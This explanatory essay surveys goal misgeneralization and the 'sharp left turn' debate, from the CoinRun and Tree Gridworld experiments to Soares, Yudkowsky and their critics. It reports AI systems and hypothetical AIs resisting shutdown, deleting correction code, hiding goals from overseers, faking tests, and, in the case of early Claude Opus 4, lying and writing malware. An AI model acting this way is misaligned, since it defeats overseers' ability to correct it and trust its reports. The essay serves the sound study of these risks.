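# Capability jumps that turn a harmless misgeneralized proxy into open conflict with overseers

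## What the scenario is and what it leaves out

A machine-learning model can learn a goal that differs from the one its developers intended and still behave just as they hoped. In an example from *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023), developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. Coins are the only gold things in the training environment, so a model that wants gold coins and a model that wants gold things in general act the same way and get the same score. Nobody can tell which model they have until gold cupcakes appear that are easier to get than the coins. Then the model that wants gold coins keeps collecting them, while the other goes for the cupcakes.

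One worry in AI safety is that a model's harmless but slightly wrong goal could become dangerous if the model became far more capable. While the model is weak, this proxy goal leads to the same actions as the intended goal. After a capability jump, a rise in ability that is large compared with the range over which developers trained and tested the model, pursuing the proxy may lead the model to do something destructive. It may also lead the model to resist its overseers, the people who monitor it and can correct it or shut it down. The conflict would be open, meaning that the model acts against their wishes without concealing its goal. It need not have deceived them beforehand.

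### Goal misgeneralization

The underlying failure is called goal misgeneralization, and it has two slightly different definitions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines it for reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts an agent so that actions leading to a numerical reward become more likely. An agent trained on a reward *R* has misgeneralized its goal if, in conditions unlike training, it earns little *R* but still acts capably and appears to optimize some other reward *R′*.

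An agent that acts aimlessly also earns little *R*, so the definition must distinguish it from an agent pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues compare two probabilities for the path τ that an agent takes: p_agt(τ), its probability if the agent is pursuing some goal from a range of possible goals, and p_dev(τ), its probability if a fixed rule without any goal produced it. They count behavior as goal misgeneralization if reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over the agent's paths. They tested this on paths they had constructed in a small grid world. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that the wrong-goal path came from a goal-directed agent, compared with 0.07 for the path of an aimless policy. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

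Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the idea to any system that learns, and add the condition that the model must be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new setting. By "capable" they mean that a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief extra training, would get it to do the task well there. Otherwise, the failure is one of capability. One agent they tested had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they instead gave it a partner that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the result was goal misgeneralization. The agent followed the partner despite repeated penalties that it could observe, and scored far worse than random movement.

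The reward in this experiment was correct. A flawed reward is a separate problem called goal misspecification. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that one model can have both this problem and goal misgeneralization.

Both definitions concern behaviour. Shah and colleagues say that a model needn't represent a goal internally, or "desire" anything, to meet theirs. The capability-jump scenario also requires the model to plan, because it involves turning a proxy into new and destructive plans. Carlsmith assumes planning from the outset and concedes that the assumption isn't innocuous.

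The standard demonstration, now mostly of historical interest, is Langosco and colleagues' experiment with CoinRun, a simple platform game. They trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million timesteps. The coin was the only thing worth points, 10 in all, and it always sat at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

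"Run right" and "run to the wall" would both explain this, so the team made the end wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. However, the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, so two components of one agent had learned different proxies.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But the researchers in both cases knew which feature to vary.

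Evidence from language models is newer and less clear. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model with downloadable weights, in a grid world. The model navigated in a recognizably goal-directed way, but cues that resembled goals and were irrelevant to the task biased its behaviour. This is a much weaker failure than the one in CoinRun, where the wrong goal fully replaced the intended one. Small biases may matter more in agents that work through long tasks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a slight difference between the intended and the learned objective can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. It also finds that the evidence for process reward models, which grade a model's reasoning step by step, doesn't show that they catch an agent pursuing the wrong objective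 over a long run.

### Which kind of model is at issue

Carlsmith sorts the models that training might produce into four classes and explains most of them by analogy with engineers who make widgets for a company.

- A **training saint** pursues the specified goal, the thing that training in fact rewards. This is the engineer who is simply trying to make the widgets that the company's reviews reward.
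- A **misgeneralized non-training-gamer** pursues a proxy goal and takes no interest in its own scores. This engineer is working on a somewhat different widget, similar enough to earn good reviews.
- A **reward-on-the-episode seeker** understands how its training works and wants a high score for its own sake. (An episode is the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to optimize.) The engineer here just likes good reviews.
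- A **schemer** also aims at a high score, but as a way to gain power later for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith compares one common type to an engineer who would rather compose music, whose employer has a machine that keeps adjusting the engineer's brain, and who makes excellent widgets so that the machine leaves the love of music alone.

The last two classes are training-gamers, who understand the training process and deliberately aim to do well by it. The capability-jump scenario is about the second class. Carlsmith expects that real models may mix these motivations, so one model may fit more than one class.

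Carlsmith briefly describes how a model might neither game its training nor plan a takeover during it, but still pursue one later because it has gone far outside its training distribution, gained new options, or started to reflect on its goals. He suggests that this is one way to read Nate Soares's "sharp left turn", a point at which capabilities extend far beyond training while alignment doesn't. Such models worry him less than schemers do because they aren't trying to defeat the tests that people run on them.

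### Four conditions

The scenario requires four things to happen in order:

1. The model learns a proxy goal.
2. At the capability it has during training, pursuing the proxy directly produces behaviour that its developers can tolerate.
3. Its capability then rises, by a lot.
4. The same goal now recommends harmful acts and resistance to correction.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) describes much of this scenario as "suboptimality alignment", in which a model with the wrong goal performs well only because of some defect in its reasoning. Its example is a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence. The robot cleans well because its world model wrongly treats cleaning as destroying dirt, and it will stop cleaning if that error is corrected.

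The second condition is easier to meet than it may look. Carlsmith points out that training hard for the highest possible score needn't remove a proxy, since a model that wants all gold things already earns the maximum in a world where the only gold things are coins. Developers can counter the proxy by showing the model varied situations in which the two goals call for different actions, and rewarding only pursuit of the intended goal. They can only do this for differences they think of.

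Few people in the field would dispute the third condition. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, assumes that AI capability is not limited to human level. The company's researchers looked for principled arguments that progress would stop at the level of the most capable people and found none.

Capability can rise by four routes:

- **Scale:** developers train a larger successor with more data and computation, by methods similar enough that it may learn the same proxy.
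- **Scaffolding:** they surround a model with software that gives it tools, memory, repeated steps or copies of itself to work with.
- **Inference compute:** they let a trained model spend more computation while it works on a task, for example on longer reasoning.
- **Deployment learning:** the model gains knowledge or skill after release, through stored notes, memory or further updates to its weights.

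The stuff-minimizing robot would fall under deployment learning. A second example from Hubinger and colleagues fits inference compute. In it, a model can reach its goal through a simple strategy that suits the developers or a complicated one that doesn't, and it behaves well until it has run long enough to come up with the complicated one.

The scenario depends most on the fourth condition, and the arguments for it are mainly thought experiments. Arbital's *Context disaster*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to produce smiles. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by doing its tasks well and pleasing its users. Once it has more options, it could pursue the same goal by giving people heroin or stretching their mouths with steel fingers.

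A longer version of *Context disaster* extends the argument to attempts to correct the AI. In its example, programmers install code that detects a certain class of bad thought, suspends the AI and lets them edit its goal. This works for a long time. Then the AI becomes more advanced, works out that the code can only reduce how well the AI achieves its current goal, and deletes the code. Both scenarios depend on an AI that fairly consistently maximizes one quantity, and how well that describes the models companies build is an open question.

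The best-known experiments don't clearly meet all of these conditions. CoinRun meets only the first two. The researchers moved the coin, but the agent was no more capable in the test than in training. The gold cupcakes example is ambiguous on this point, since the cupcakes might turn up because the world has changed or because the model can now reach a shelf that it couldn't reach before. Only the second would be a capability jump.

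A lesser-known experiment by Shah and colleagues, Tree Gridworld, comes closer. An agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. It learns continuously in an environment that is never reset. At first the agent is so bad at chopping that any improvement earns more reward, so aiming to chop sustainably and aiming to chop as fast as possible lead to the same behavior. In most runs, once the agent got good at chopping, it wiped out the forest and earned almost nothing for a long time before learning to chop sustainably. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out permanently.

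Here a tolerable proxy became destructive because the agent grew more competent, which does not happen in CoinRun. But the agent had no overseers to resist, and the training that made it competent eventually corrected its goal too. The scenario requires that correction to come too late or not at all.

### What falls outside

Scheming fails the second condition because a schemer behaves well in training in order to look good, whereas the scenario needs a goal whose direct pursuit really was tolerable. Arbital expresses the difference with inequalities. Let *V* measure how good an outcome is by human values, with 0 standing for never running the AI at all. Early on, the AI picks the policy π₁ that best serves its own goal from a narrow set of options; later it picks π₂ from a wider set. In the case that Arbital calls "more options, more problems", the programmers and the AI both expect *V*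 > 0 from π₁, and only later does the AI expect *V* < 0 from π₂. In a treacherous turn, where the AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending, the only difference is that the AI already expects *V* < 0 from π₁ while the programmers still expect *V* > 0.

One sign is a thin border, and stories about capability jumps tend to wander across it. Shah and colleagues imagine a programming model that has learned to want people to click "merge" on the code it submits. For a long time the best way to get clicks is to write useful code. As the model reads the internet it comes to understand that researchers are monitoring it and would shut it down for catastrophic behaviour, so it waits until it is confident of acting unnoticed, then hacks into other systems and steals money to bribe people to click. The story starts out as a pure case of the scenario and ends in concealment. (Its inventors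 call it quite implausible as written.)

Plain incompetence doesn't meet the first condition. A model that botches its task, or gets stuck because someone turned its view upside down, has no rival goal to pursue, and making it more capable should help. Misuse doesn't meet the fourth condition, because the harmful recommendation comes from a person's instructions, not from a goal the model learned. A model that learned only good goals in training could do the same damage by following those instructions.

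The last case the scenario excludes is a model whose goal changes, because the fourth condition requires "the same goal." The clearest current example is emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow set of data, such as harmful advice, makes a language model broadly misaligned. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups it with goal misgeneralization as a form of unintended generalization. The two are similar, but in emergent misalignment the extra training changes what the model is disposed to do, while in the capability-jump scenario the model already had the disposition before the jump. This distinction is less clear when a model learns during deployment by updating its weights, because an update that adds skill can also change the goal.

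## The view that capabilities generalize further than alignment

The most pessimistic account of what a capability jump would do comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), MIRI's Nate Soares predicts that some team will eventually train an AI that masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology so well that it threatens the whole world more or less by itself. He thinks the AI probably won't need training on its most skilled feats, just as people reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. He expects its good behaviour to prove shallow at the same time, and calls this the "sharp left turn". He expects it because he thinks capabilities generalize further than alignment, meaning that the AI's skills keep working far from the conditions of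 training but the properties that made it safe do not.

Soares doesn't think the problem is unsolvable. He compares it to mastering any other scientific field and complains that almost nobody is working on the hard part. He would call an AI "safe" even if its chance of killing more than a billion people were just under 50%.

### Why skills would carry over and goals would not

Soares argues that many different training tasks teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. Soares compares these lessons to arithmetic, where a few simple laws explain what happens whenever people pool and divide their apples. Because so many tasks push towards the same simple structure, Soares describes good thinking as an "attractor well", which systems slide into from many different starting points. Natural selection led to it without any foresight. In Soares's view, humans haven't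 slid very far down, but far enough to surpass chimpanzees at an enormous range of skills.

This structure does not determine what the system is optimizing for, which Soares calls a free parameter. The same planning ability is useful for pursuing gold coins or anything gold. Soares sees no comparably strong force pulling an AI's objective towards the one its developers prefer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, attributes the difference to the feedback each kind of error gets. When an AI has a false belief, reality "hits back". Its predictions fail, and training corrects the belief in a way that fits with everything else the AI knows. A wrong goal that agrees with the intended one on every training case causes no failed predictions and loses no reward. An AI could also hold many different goals consistently and keep them after reflection, whereas there is roughly one right answer to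 what the world is like.

This premise is probably the most solid part of the case, because it doesn't depend on how fast AI improves or how powerful it becomes. CoinRun is already a small-scale example of it. But the premise supports only part of the view. Training works against a wrong goal whenever the goal leads to behaviour that developers notice and penalize, so the premise implies that some error in the goal can survive training, but not how large that error will be.

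The last step concerns habits that developers deliberately train into a model, such as accepting shutdown. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the AI keeps running, so a capable planner has an instrumental incentive to avoid shutdown. Soares expects this incentive to wear down the trained habit, much as the development of arithmetic eliminated people's earlier mistakes in adding. Yudkowsky compares training an AI to be "corrigible", or willing to accept correction, to teaching a student of arithmetic that 222 + 222 = 555 as a special case. The student might learn to give that answer on the exercises, but will probably stop once the problems look different. Yudkowsky adds that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent mathematical description of an agent that lets people shut it down without actively seeking to be shut down.

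Much depends on whether deference is one of the AI's goals or a habit added on top of them. If the AI wants to be correctable, better planning should make it better at being correctable. In a follow-up essay, Soares considers this kind of reply, which suggests that there may be a wide range of roughly right values, such as keeping one's impact low and deferring to operators, and that an AI needn't be very clever to see that its operators don't want it to kill everyone. Soares grants that these values may be easier targets than all of human values, but answers that nobody knows how to aim an AI at them in a way that lasts through the jump in capabilities.

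### The OpenMind story

Soares illustrates the argument with an invented company called OpenMind. Its team trains AI systems in many video games and simulated environments, and gets one to pursue an objective that the operators described in English. They train it to let certain characters remove it from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown. They stop it from strip-mining in Minecraft, as practice for keeping its impact low. They give it moral dilemmas, such as whether to poison the operator's opponent, and it learns to answer these as well as it learns anything else. The team concludes that alignment was easy after all.

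Then the system takes the sharp left turn. OpenMind had trained it out of convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, and this training carries over well because it made the system's thinking more accurate, but the training to accept shutdown fails.

Soares doesn't think the moral dilemmas come close to solving the problem. He points out that chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but says this gives no reason to think that an enhanced chimpanzee would be more willing than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger once it understood what hunger evolved for. He expects models to keep improving on such measures before the turn, and expects this to create false confidence.

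A test problem that Soares takes from Yudkowsky shows more clearly what OpenMind lacks. An AI must put two strawberries on a plate and then do nothing else. The strawberries must be identical at the level of cells, though not of molecules, and copying cells requires great capability. Making a strawberry rather than something else shows that the developers can direct the AI, and stopping afterwards shows that it is corrigible (or that it understands very well what people mean by doing nothing). Soares's follow-up describes an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This problem is easier because the AI needn't stop and diamond has a simple physical definition. Soares thinks we have basically no idea how to build even that AI, because after the turn it would wander off and do something else.

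The system in the OpenMind story didn't deceive anyone before the turn. Its training worked on the cases the team tried, so its story begins like that of the misgeneralized non-training-gamer. After the turn, however, Soares expects the AI to want to avoid shutdown and to deceive its operators "if it's useful to do so". Presumably it has a reason to hide its new plans while they can easily switch it off, but not once it has moved beyond their control. The openly conflicting model is therefore only one version of Soares's story, and he doesn't say in the essay that it's the most likely one.

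### Human evolution as the precedent

Soares supports this with an analogy to natural selection, which "trained" our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success at passing on one's genes, including through relatives). Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. These drives served fitness well, and apes couldn't have reasoned about fitness anyway. Humans later became able to understand it, but they kept eating and having sex for the same reasons as before, and they invented condoms. Soares notes that they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of food and told them to calculate their fitness instead.

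The drives closely resemble a proxy goal. They stayed much the same while the animals that had them became more capable, and behaviour that had suited the "training objective" stopped suiting it. Soares also points out that many clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but hardly any want to replace their love of good meals with a desire for reproductive success. On this view, understanding what one was trained for does not give one a motive to pursue it.

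By Yudkowsky's rough figures, the rise of modern humans took about 50,000 years. Farming came some 40,000 years into it without breaking the link between human behaviour and reproduction, which broke only with a late burst of technology that included contraception. If one accepts the analogy, a long record of good behaviour under rising capability is not very reassuring.

The analogy is also used to argue that AI capability will jump at all. Some people object that before a small team could build a world-threatening AI, a larger actor such as a state would have a slightly weaker one and could use it to stop any single AI from taking control of the future. Soares replies that the one example we have of intelligence developing contains a sharp kink: with their machines, humans far exceed other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. He lists the usual answers (natural selection wasn't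 optimizing very intelligently, humans weren't so far above the trend, or culture was an invention that can't happen twice) but doesn't argue the point further, saying that he is "flatly summarizing" his position. The essay therefore gives much less reason to expect a jump of this size than to expect that goals would fail to keep up with one.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a more general objection in the first comment under the essay. He argued that AI development is like human evolution in some ways and unlike it in others, and that any solution to alignment will exploit at least one of the differences. Pointing to humans therefore doesn't help distinguish proposals that use a difference well from those that don't. Ngo also asked whether raising a child counts as a real example of developing an intelligence, and if not, why not. Other critics dispute the comparison itself. *Does human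 evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* attributes the human jump in capabilities to causes peculiar to evolution. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes the alternative in its title. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* first presents the case through evolution, then replaces the analogy.

### Gains that training doesn't supply

One natural objection is that training shapes skills and goals together. In his follow-up, Soares attributes it to an imaginary Vivek Hebbar and warns that the dialogues may misrepresent the real people. On this view, each training update carries a little information about how to act effectively and a little about what the developers value. If the developers could score outcomes correctly, they could keep training until the model was both capable and aligned.

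Soares answers that this assumes all of the AI's cognitive gains come from training. Much of what modern humans can do is stored in their culture and textbooks, and very little in their genomes. An AI might likewise "snowball", gaining abilities through its own learning and reasoning, and nothing in that process would teach it what its developers want. Soares imagines Evan Hubinger observing that capability and alignment are tightly coupled in current methods, but sees little reason to expect them to stay coupled after the turn.

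The same reply also counts against plans that rely on watching the AI closely. In one such plan, developers train a second system to report what the AI knows, so that they can catch the AI contemplating deception and correct it by further training. Soares objects that if the new abilities didn't come from training, further training may not remove the new problem easily or quickly. He adds that the AI's concepts may change faster than the reporting system can follow. He imagines a scientist who scans the brains of mammals throughout their evolution and gets good at reading what they see, but whose scanner is of little use once one species invents abstract mathematics.

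The strength of Hebbar's objection depends on how capability rises. It looks fairly strong when developers train a larger successor, because they can apply alignment training throughout. It's weaker for a finished model that gains ability from its own notes, better tools or longer reasoning, because the developers may not be giving any feedback on its goals while that happens.

### Context disasters

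Yudkowsky had an earlier version of the worry that needs neither an attractor nor a kink. In what he calls a "context disaster", an AI behaves well while it is weak, but its good behaviour fails to predict good outcomes once it is smarter or less confined. In all such cases, according to Arbital, the same decision system produces a new problem in a new context, without the AI developing in an unstable way, as with the AI that wants smiles.

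The idea is a reply to what the philosopher John Danaher called the safety test objection, which holds that rigorously testing an AI in a constrained environment before release should ensure that it is friendly. Arbital compares this to drawing at random from a barrel, which gives statistical guarantees about later draws from that barrel but none about draws from a second one. An AI before and after a large gain in capability is more like two barrels than one. This doesn't prove that the tests are worthless, since similar barrels may have similar contents, and Arbital concedes that the question "is not settled by simple mathematical considerations". The question is then how surprised we should be if good behaviour in development fails to carry over, and Arbital puts the pessimists' answer at about 1 on a scale from 1 to 10.

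Besides wider options and the treacherous turn, Arbital describes a possible failure called "revving into the red", in which harder thinking sends some part of the system down a strange path. For example, an AI that sets no upper limit on how much an outcome can matter might act sensibly while it considers only ordinary explanations of what it sees. With more computing power, it starts to consider explanations in which the universe is unimaginably larger, and tiny chances of gigantic effects dominate its decisions.

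Gradual progress may not make an AI's wider options harmless, even if small failures come before large ones. In Arbital's fable of the smile-making AI, the AI gets control of some simple robots, discovers that tickling people makes them smile, and starts tickling them. Its programmers edit its goal to rule out smiles produced this way. The edit blocks one expression of the underlying tendency but leaves the tendency in place, so a smarter version of the AI is likely to find the nearest strategy that nobody has blocked. When the AI later learns about heroin, it remembers the tickling incident and can predict that its programmers would edit its goal again, so it refrains from using heroin to produce smiles and behaves as reassuringly as it can.

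At that point the fable has become a treacherous turn, and the correction has taught the AI to hide. This suggests that when options widen slowly, developers get warnings, but a model that understands the corrections may learn to conceal its goal. Open conflict without prior deception seems likelier when many options arrive at once, before the model has had a chance to learn what its overseers punish. But this is only a fable, and it assumes an AI that remembers being corrected and treats the correction as a loss.

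### What the view has to claim

"Sharp left turn" suggests something sudden, and critics often attack it on that ground. The view can survive without suddenness. Its core consists of three claims:

1. An AI system becomes able to do impressive things in many domains for which nobody optimized it.
2. The techniques that kept earlier systems aligned fail during this transition.
3. People don't prevent the transition or restore alignment in time.

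The view doesn't require ability to rise in all domains at once or in a discrete step, though either would make matters worse. If ability rises everywhere at once, developers can't learn from a failure in one domain before the next one matters. If it rises in a step, they may not notice until it's over. Yudkowsky thinks fast gains are likely and may almost simultaneously break many of the conditions that alignment depended on. But the third claim could also come true slowly, if people saw the problem and couldn't make progress on it quickly enough. Soares also denies that the view requires recursive self-improvement, a runaway process in which an AI improves its own design. Humans outstripped the other animals without being able to rewrite their own minds.

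Soares holds a strong version of the second claim, that existing techniques are of the wrong kind and that almost no current research attacks the central difficulty. A weaker version is that some technique in use happens not to work on the new system, for instance because it relied on reading concepts the system no longer uses. The capability-jump scenario needs only the weaker version, which can be true of one company's model even if Soares is wrong about the field as a whole. In that case, a better technique might have prevented the failure.

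### The version in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *IABIED Book Review* quotes its thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. This pessimism predates the book. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls that in April 2022 a MIRI co-founder announced "death with dignity" as the organization's new strategy, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke.

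The analogy with natural selection is still the main argument of the relevant chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", but the book describes the AI's goals differently. OpenMind's system had an objective that its operators had described in English, and it seemed to be pursuing it. The AI in the book has a tangle of odd drives. In an example from the book's online supplement, someone trains an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to like moving its arm in smooth patterns, getting approving looks, or seeing bright colours, and most likely it ends up with a collection of such preferences. All of them lead to a red barn for now, but nobody knows what they would lead to if the AI became much smarter. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of the supplement, says that the AI needn't resent anyone and that human extinction would be a side effect.

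This claim is broader than the one about a slightly wrong proxy. Wanting gold things is close to wanting gold coins, so someone could argue that such a small error would do limited damage. That argument is harder to make about a fondness for smooth arm movements. But the book has to explain why drives so unlike helpfulness produce helpful behaviour so reliably.

The supplement takes this up in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* It asks how to tell an AI that deeply wants to help from one whose drives merely line up with helpfulness under typical conditions. Both would be helpful most of the time, so Yudkowsky and Soares look at unusual conditions, and they offer a long list of cases, mainly from 2025:

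- In tests, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-propagating malware.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming tasks by faking the tests. One user reported that it apologized when caught and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.
- ChatGPT and other chatbots encouraged some users' delusions, in some cases over many hours.
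- Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box in a misguided attempt to protect them.

Yudkowsky and Soares put particular weight on the delusions. When someone asks a model in the abstract whether it should encourage a psychotic person's beliefs, it recognizes that this is harmful and unethical. They take this as early evidence that an AI can know what friendliness is without acting on it. (Another page of the supplement makes a similar point about training on human writing: learning facts about the word "kindness" doesn't make an AI steer towards kindness as people mean it.)

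The list is mixed evidence for the capability-jump scenario. The early Opus 4 was deceptive, which puts it closer to scheming. The Minecraft case looks most like a harmless goal pursued openly and badly, but it could also be incompetence. Encouraging delusions is open and harmful, but according to the supplement, the model may simply lose access to what it knows six hours into a conversation. None of these cases compares the same model, or the same goal, before and after a rise in capability. They do count against the idea that current training reliably produces a model whose goals exactly match its developers'.

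### Whether anything could count against it

Soares expected readers to object that the view is unfalsifiable, since he plans to keep believing that alignment is hard while evidence arrives that it is easy. He replies that he isn't planning to ignore evidence, but is naming in advance some results that wouldn't count against his view, such as language models learning to answer moral questions as well as other questions. He could change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined his model, or if AI passed certain thresholds of capability without a turn. He can't specify the thresholds but hopes to recognize them. A full superintelligence that never took the turn would also convince him, but too late to be useful. He admits that people who are sceptical now are likely to stay sceptical until it's too late, because we already have most of the warning evidence he expects.

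This answer is honest but incomplete. Listing in advance the results that don't matter is better than dismissing them afterwards, but someone who wants to test the view needs to know which results do matter, and "I'll know it when I see it" doesn't help. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* has since renewed the charge, directing its criticism at the 2025 book as the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom.

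The book is easier to test than the 2022 essay, because its supplement specifies a kind of evidence that would support the theory. If strange drives show up in unusual and high-pressure situations, and bad behaviour there supports the theory, then consistently good behaviour there should count against it, at least for models that aren't faking it. But Yudkowsky and Soares warn that lessons from today's language models may not transfer to a superintelligence, whose design may be very different.

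A sceptic disputes that gap in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. The sceptic accepts that conditions in which mistakes are survivable differ from conditions in which they are not, but says the two might still be alike in the respects that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Showing that the move from one to the other is dangerous requires an argument about what changes between them. Soares offers the attractor and the instrumental incentives as that argument, so the case depends on whether he is right about them.

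### Whether accurate thinking brings goals with it

In the same comment, Ngo also grants that thinking accurately, as scientists do, and pursuing goals coherently, for instance by avoiding shutdown, both have a lot of logical structure. But he asks why an AI would learn the second before, or at about the same time as, it becomes superhumanly good at the first. If it learned the first much earlier, people could have an excellent scientist with no settled goal to defend, and they might use it to work on alignment before any AI turned against them.

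Ngo's impression is that Yudkowsky regards the two abilities as basically the same structure, and that does seem to be Yudkowsky's position. Yudkowsky groups together the questions "what is the world like?", "how do I find out?" and "which of my actions would give the world certain properties?", and expects training to push a system toward answering all of them. Ngo replies that two abilities can share a structure and still emerge at very different times, and he offers a parallel from physics. Matter and energy are in a deep sense the same thing, so someone before the industrial revolution might have reasoned that people who were about to harness superhuman amounts of energy would soon create superhuman amounts of matter. That conclusion would have been wrong, because it takes an enormous amount of energy to make a small amount of matter.

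*Sharp Left Turn*, a later review of Soares's essay, offers a mechanism that partly answers him. Early in training, a neural network is a fuzzy collection of heuristics that together roughly optimize for some goals. Heuristics that are better at achieving long-term goals tend to score better, so training strengthens them and the whole network comes to resemble them. The network may instead switch abruptly to being a single coherent agent. Either way, training directly favours being good at pursuing goals because it earns reward, so this ability needn't arise as a by-product of accurate thinking.

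That explains why coherence should come at some point when developers train a model to get things done. It doesn't give the reason Ngo asked for to think coherence comes as early as superhuman science, and the reviewer admits to not understanding the problem well. According to the review, training pushes towards a more coherent agent, but not towards one with the same goals as the fuzzy collection it replaces. The new agent's goal may therefore have little to do with the harmless proxy that developers saw the old network pursue. In that case alignment fails because the goal changed during the jump, and studying how the earlier proxy behaves under greater capability would not have predicted the new goal.

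## The view that alignment carries over to more capable systems

Several researchers reject Soares's claim and expect a model's good behaviour to mostly survive as it becomes more capable. Some even think it will carry over better than the model's skills do. Their arguments mostly don't depend on one another.

### Why humans leapt ahead

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that human capabilities rose sharply, but attributes this to the removal of a bottleneck on passing learning between generations. Animals lose nearly all of what they learn when they die. They pass on their genes, which natural selection changes slowly. By Pope's rough figures, a brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Culture let humans pass on some of what they learned, so knowledge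 began to accumulate. Even if only one part in 10,000 was passed on, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

On this account, brains had been improving smoothly, and the start of cultural transmission was a one-time event. Pope thinks AI has no comparable one-time gain still to come, because language models already learn from what earlier generations of people wrote down. Their developers also put most of their computation into one large training run rather than into millions of short-lived learners that they then delete. Pope doubts that all the tuning OpenAI did for GPT-4 used as much computation as the final run, whereas a lifetime's learning and a step of natural selection differed by a factor of about a billion.

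Pope also disputes Soares's argument about goals, in which the modern world is a new environment where drives shaped on the savanna misfire. He replies that evolution shaped people's behaviour only indirectly, by producing learning rules and a reward system through which each person then learned from their own surroundings. He concludes that an ancient human and a modern one come from two different training runs, so comparing them can't show what happens when one trained system meets a new situation.

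Developers directly train the behaviour they want, and can step in while the system is learning. Pope says that to repeat evolution's failure, they would have to build a learner whose objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimization than they use themselves, and leave it unsupervised. He compares this to a car company that fits landmines as hubcaps, and says other car makers have nothing to learn from its explosions.

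Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, thinks Pope's argument goes too far. If understanding the mechanism behind a precedent made the precedent worthless, we would have to reject most arguments from precedent, and sceptics don't apply that standard elsewhere. A commenter under Pope's essay points out that humans leapt ahead a second time, when farming societies pulled far ahead of other groups that already had culture, so the start of cultural transmission can't be the whole explanation. Pope could answer that knowledge speeds up its own growth, but then the same might happen with AI.

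Pope's criticism seems stronger on goals than on capabilities. Even if it succeeds completely, it removes only one of the pessimists' arguments. Yudkowsky's point that a wrong goal can go unpunished in training doesn't depend on evolution. Neither does the CoinRun result, in which a single trained system pursued the wrong goal in a new situation.

### Whether humans really abandoned evolution's "goal"

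Other critics keep the analogy and dispute what happened in it. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment*, argues that only the score matters, and that humans have one of the highest scores ever. If a typical species of great ape gets 1 for replicating its genes, humans get more than 10,000. Condoms are a detail. If rising intelligence usually broke the link with reproduction, we might expect to find the ruined cities of clever species that stopped breeding, and nobody has found any. (Cannell concedes that if it had happened to our own ancestors, we wouldn't be here to notice.)

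Grace (2024), in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, defines the goal more broadly, arguing that natural selection favours whatever tends to exist, whether or not it has genes. She thinks humanity has a decent chance of lasting a very long time and spreading to other galaxies, which surprises her because humans reached this position with a bundle of urges suited to 200,000 BC. She also sees a large chance that we will ruin that prospect.

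In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares looks at what individual people want. He imagines someone offering to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that does the same work for your genes more efficiently. In a harsher version, they offer to kill you and turn your atoms into something that spreads your genes as well as those atoms can. Someone who maximized fitness would accept both offers. Soares grants that people care about their children, but he thinks most would still love them if the children moved to silicon and no longer had genomes.

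Soares treats this as uncontroversial and separates it from a claim he expects people to dispute. He thinks the future wouldn't be particularly good if an AI valued goodness only in the way that humans value fitness, because hard optimization would exaggerate the mismatch.

Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Commenters told Cannell that selection favours genes that increase their share of a population, so it can spread a gene that slightly helps its carriers but drives the species to extinction. Cannell replied that by this standard, a gene that cut a population from a million to ten would be a complete success if all ten carried it. Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, denies that fitness was ever a target and thinks evolution, if anything, suggests robust generalization.

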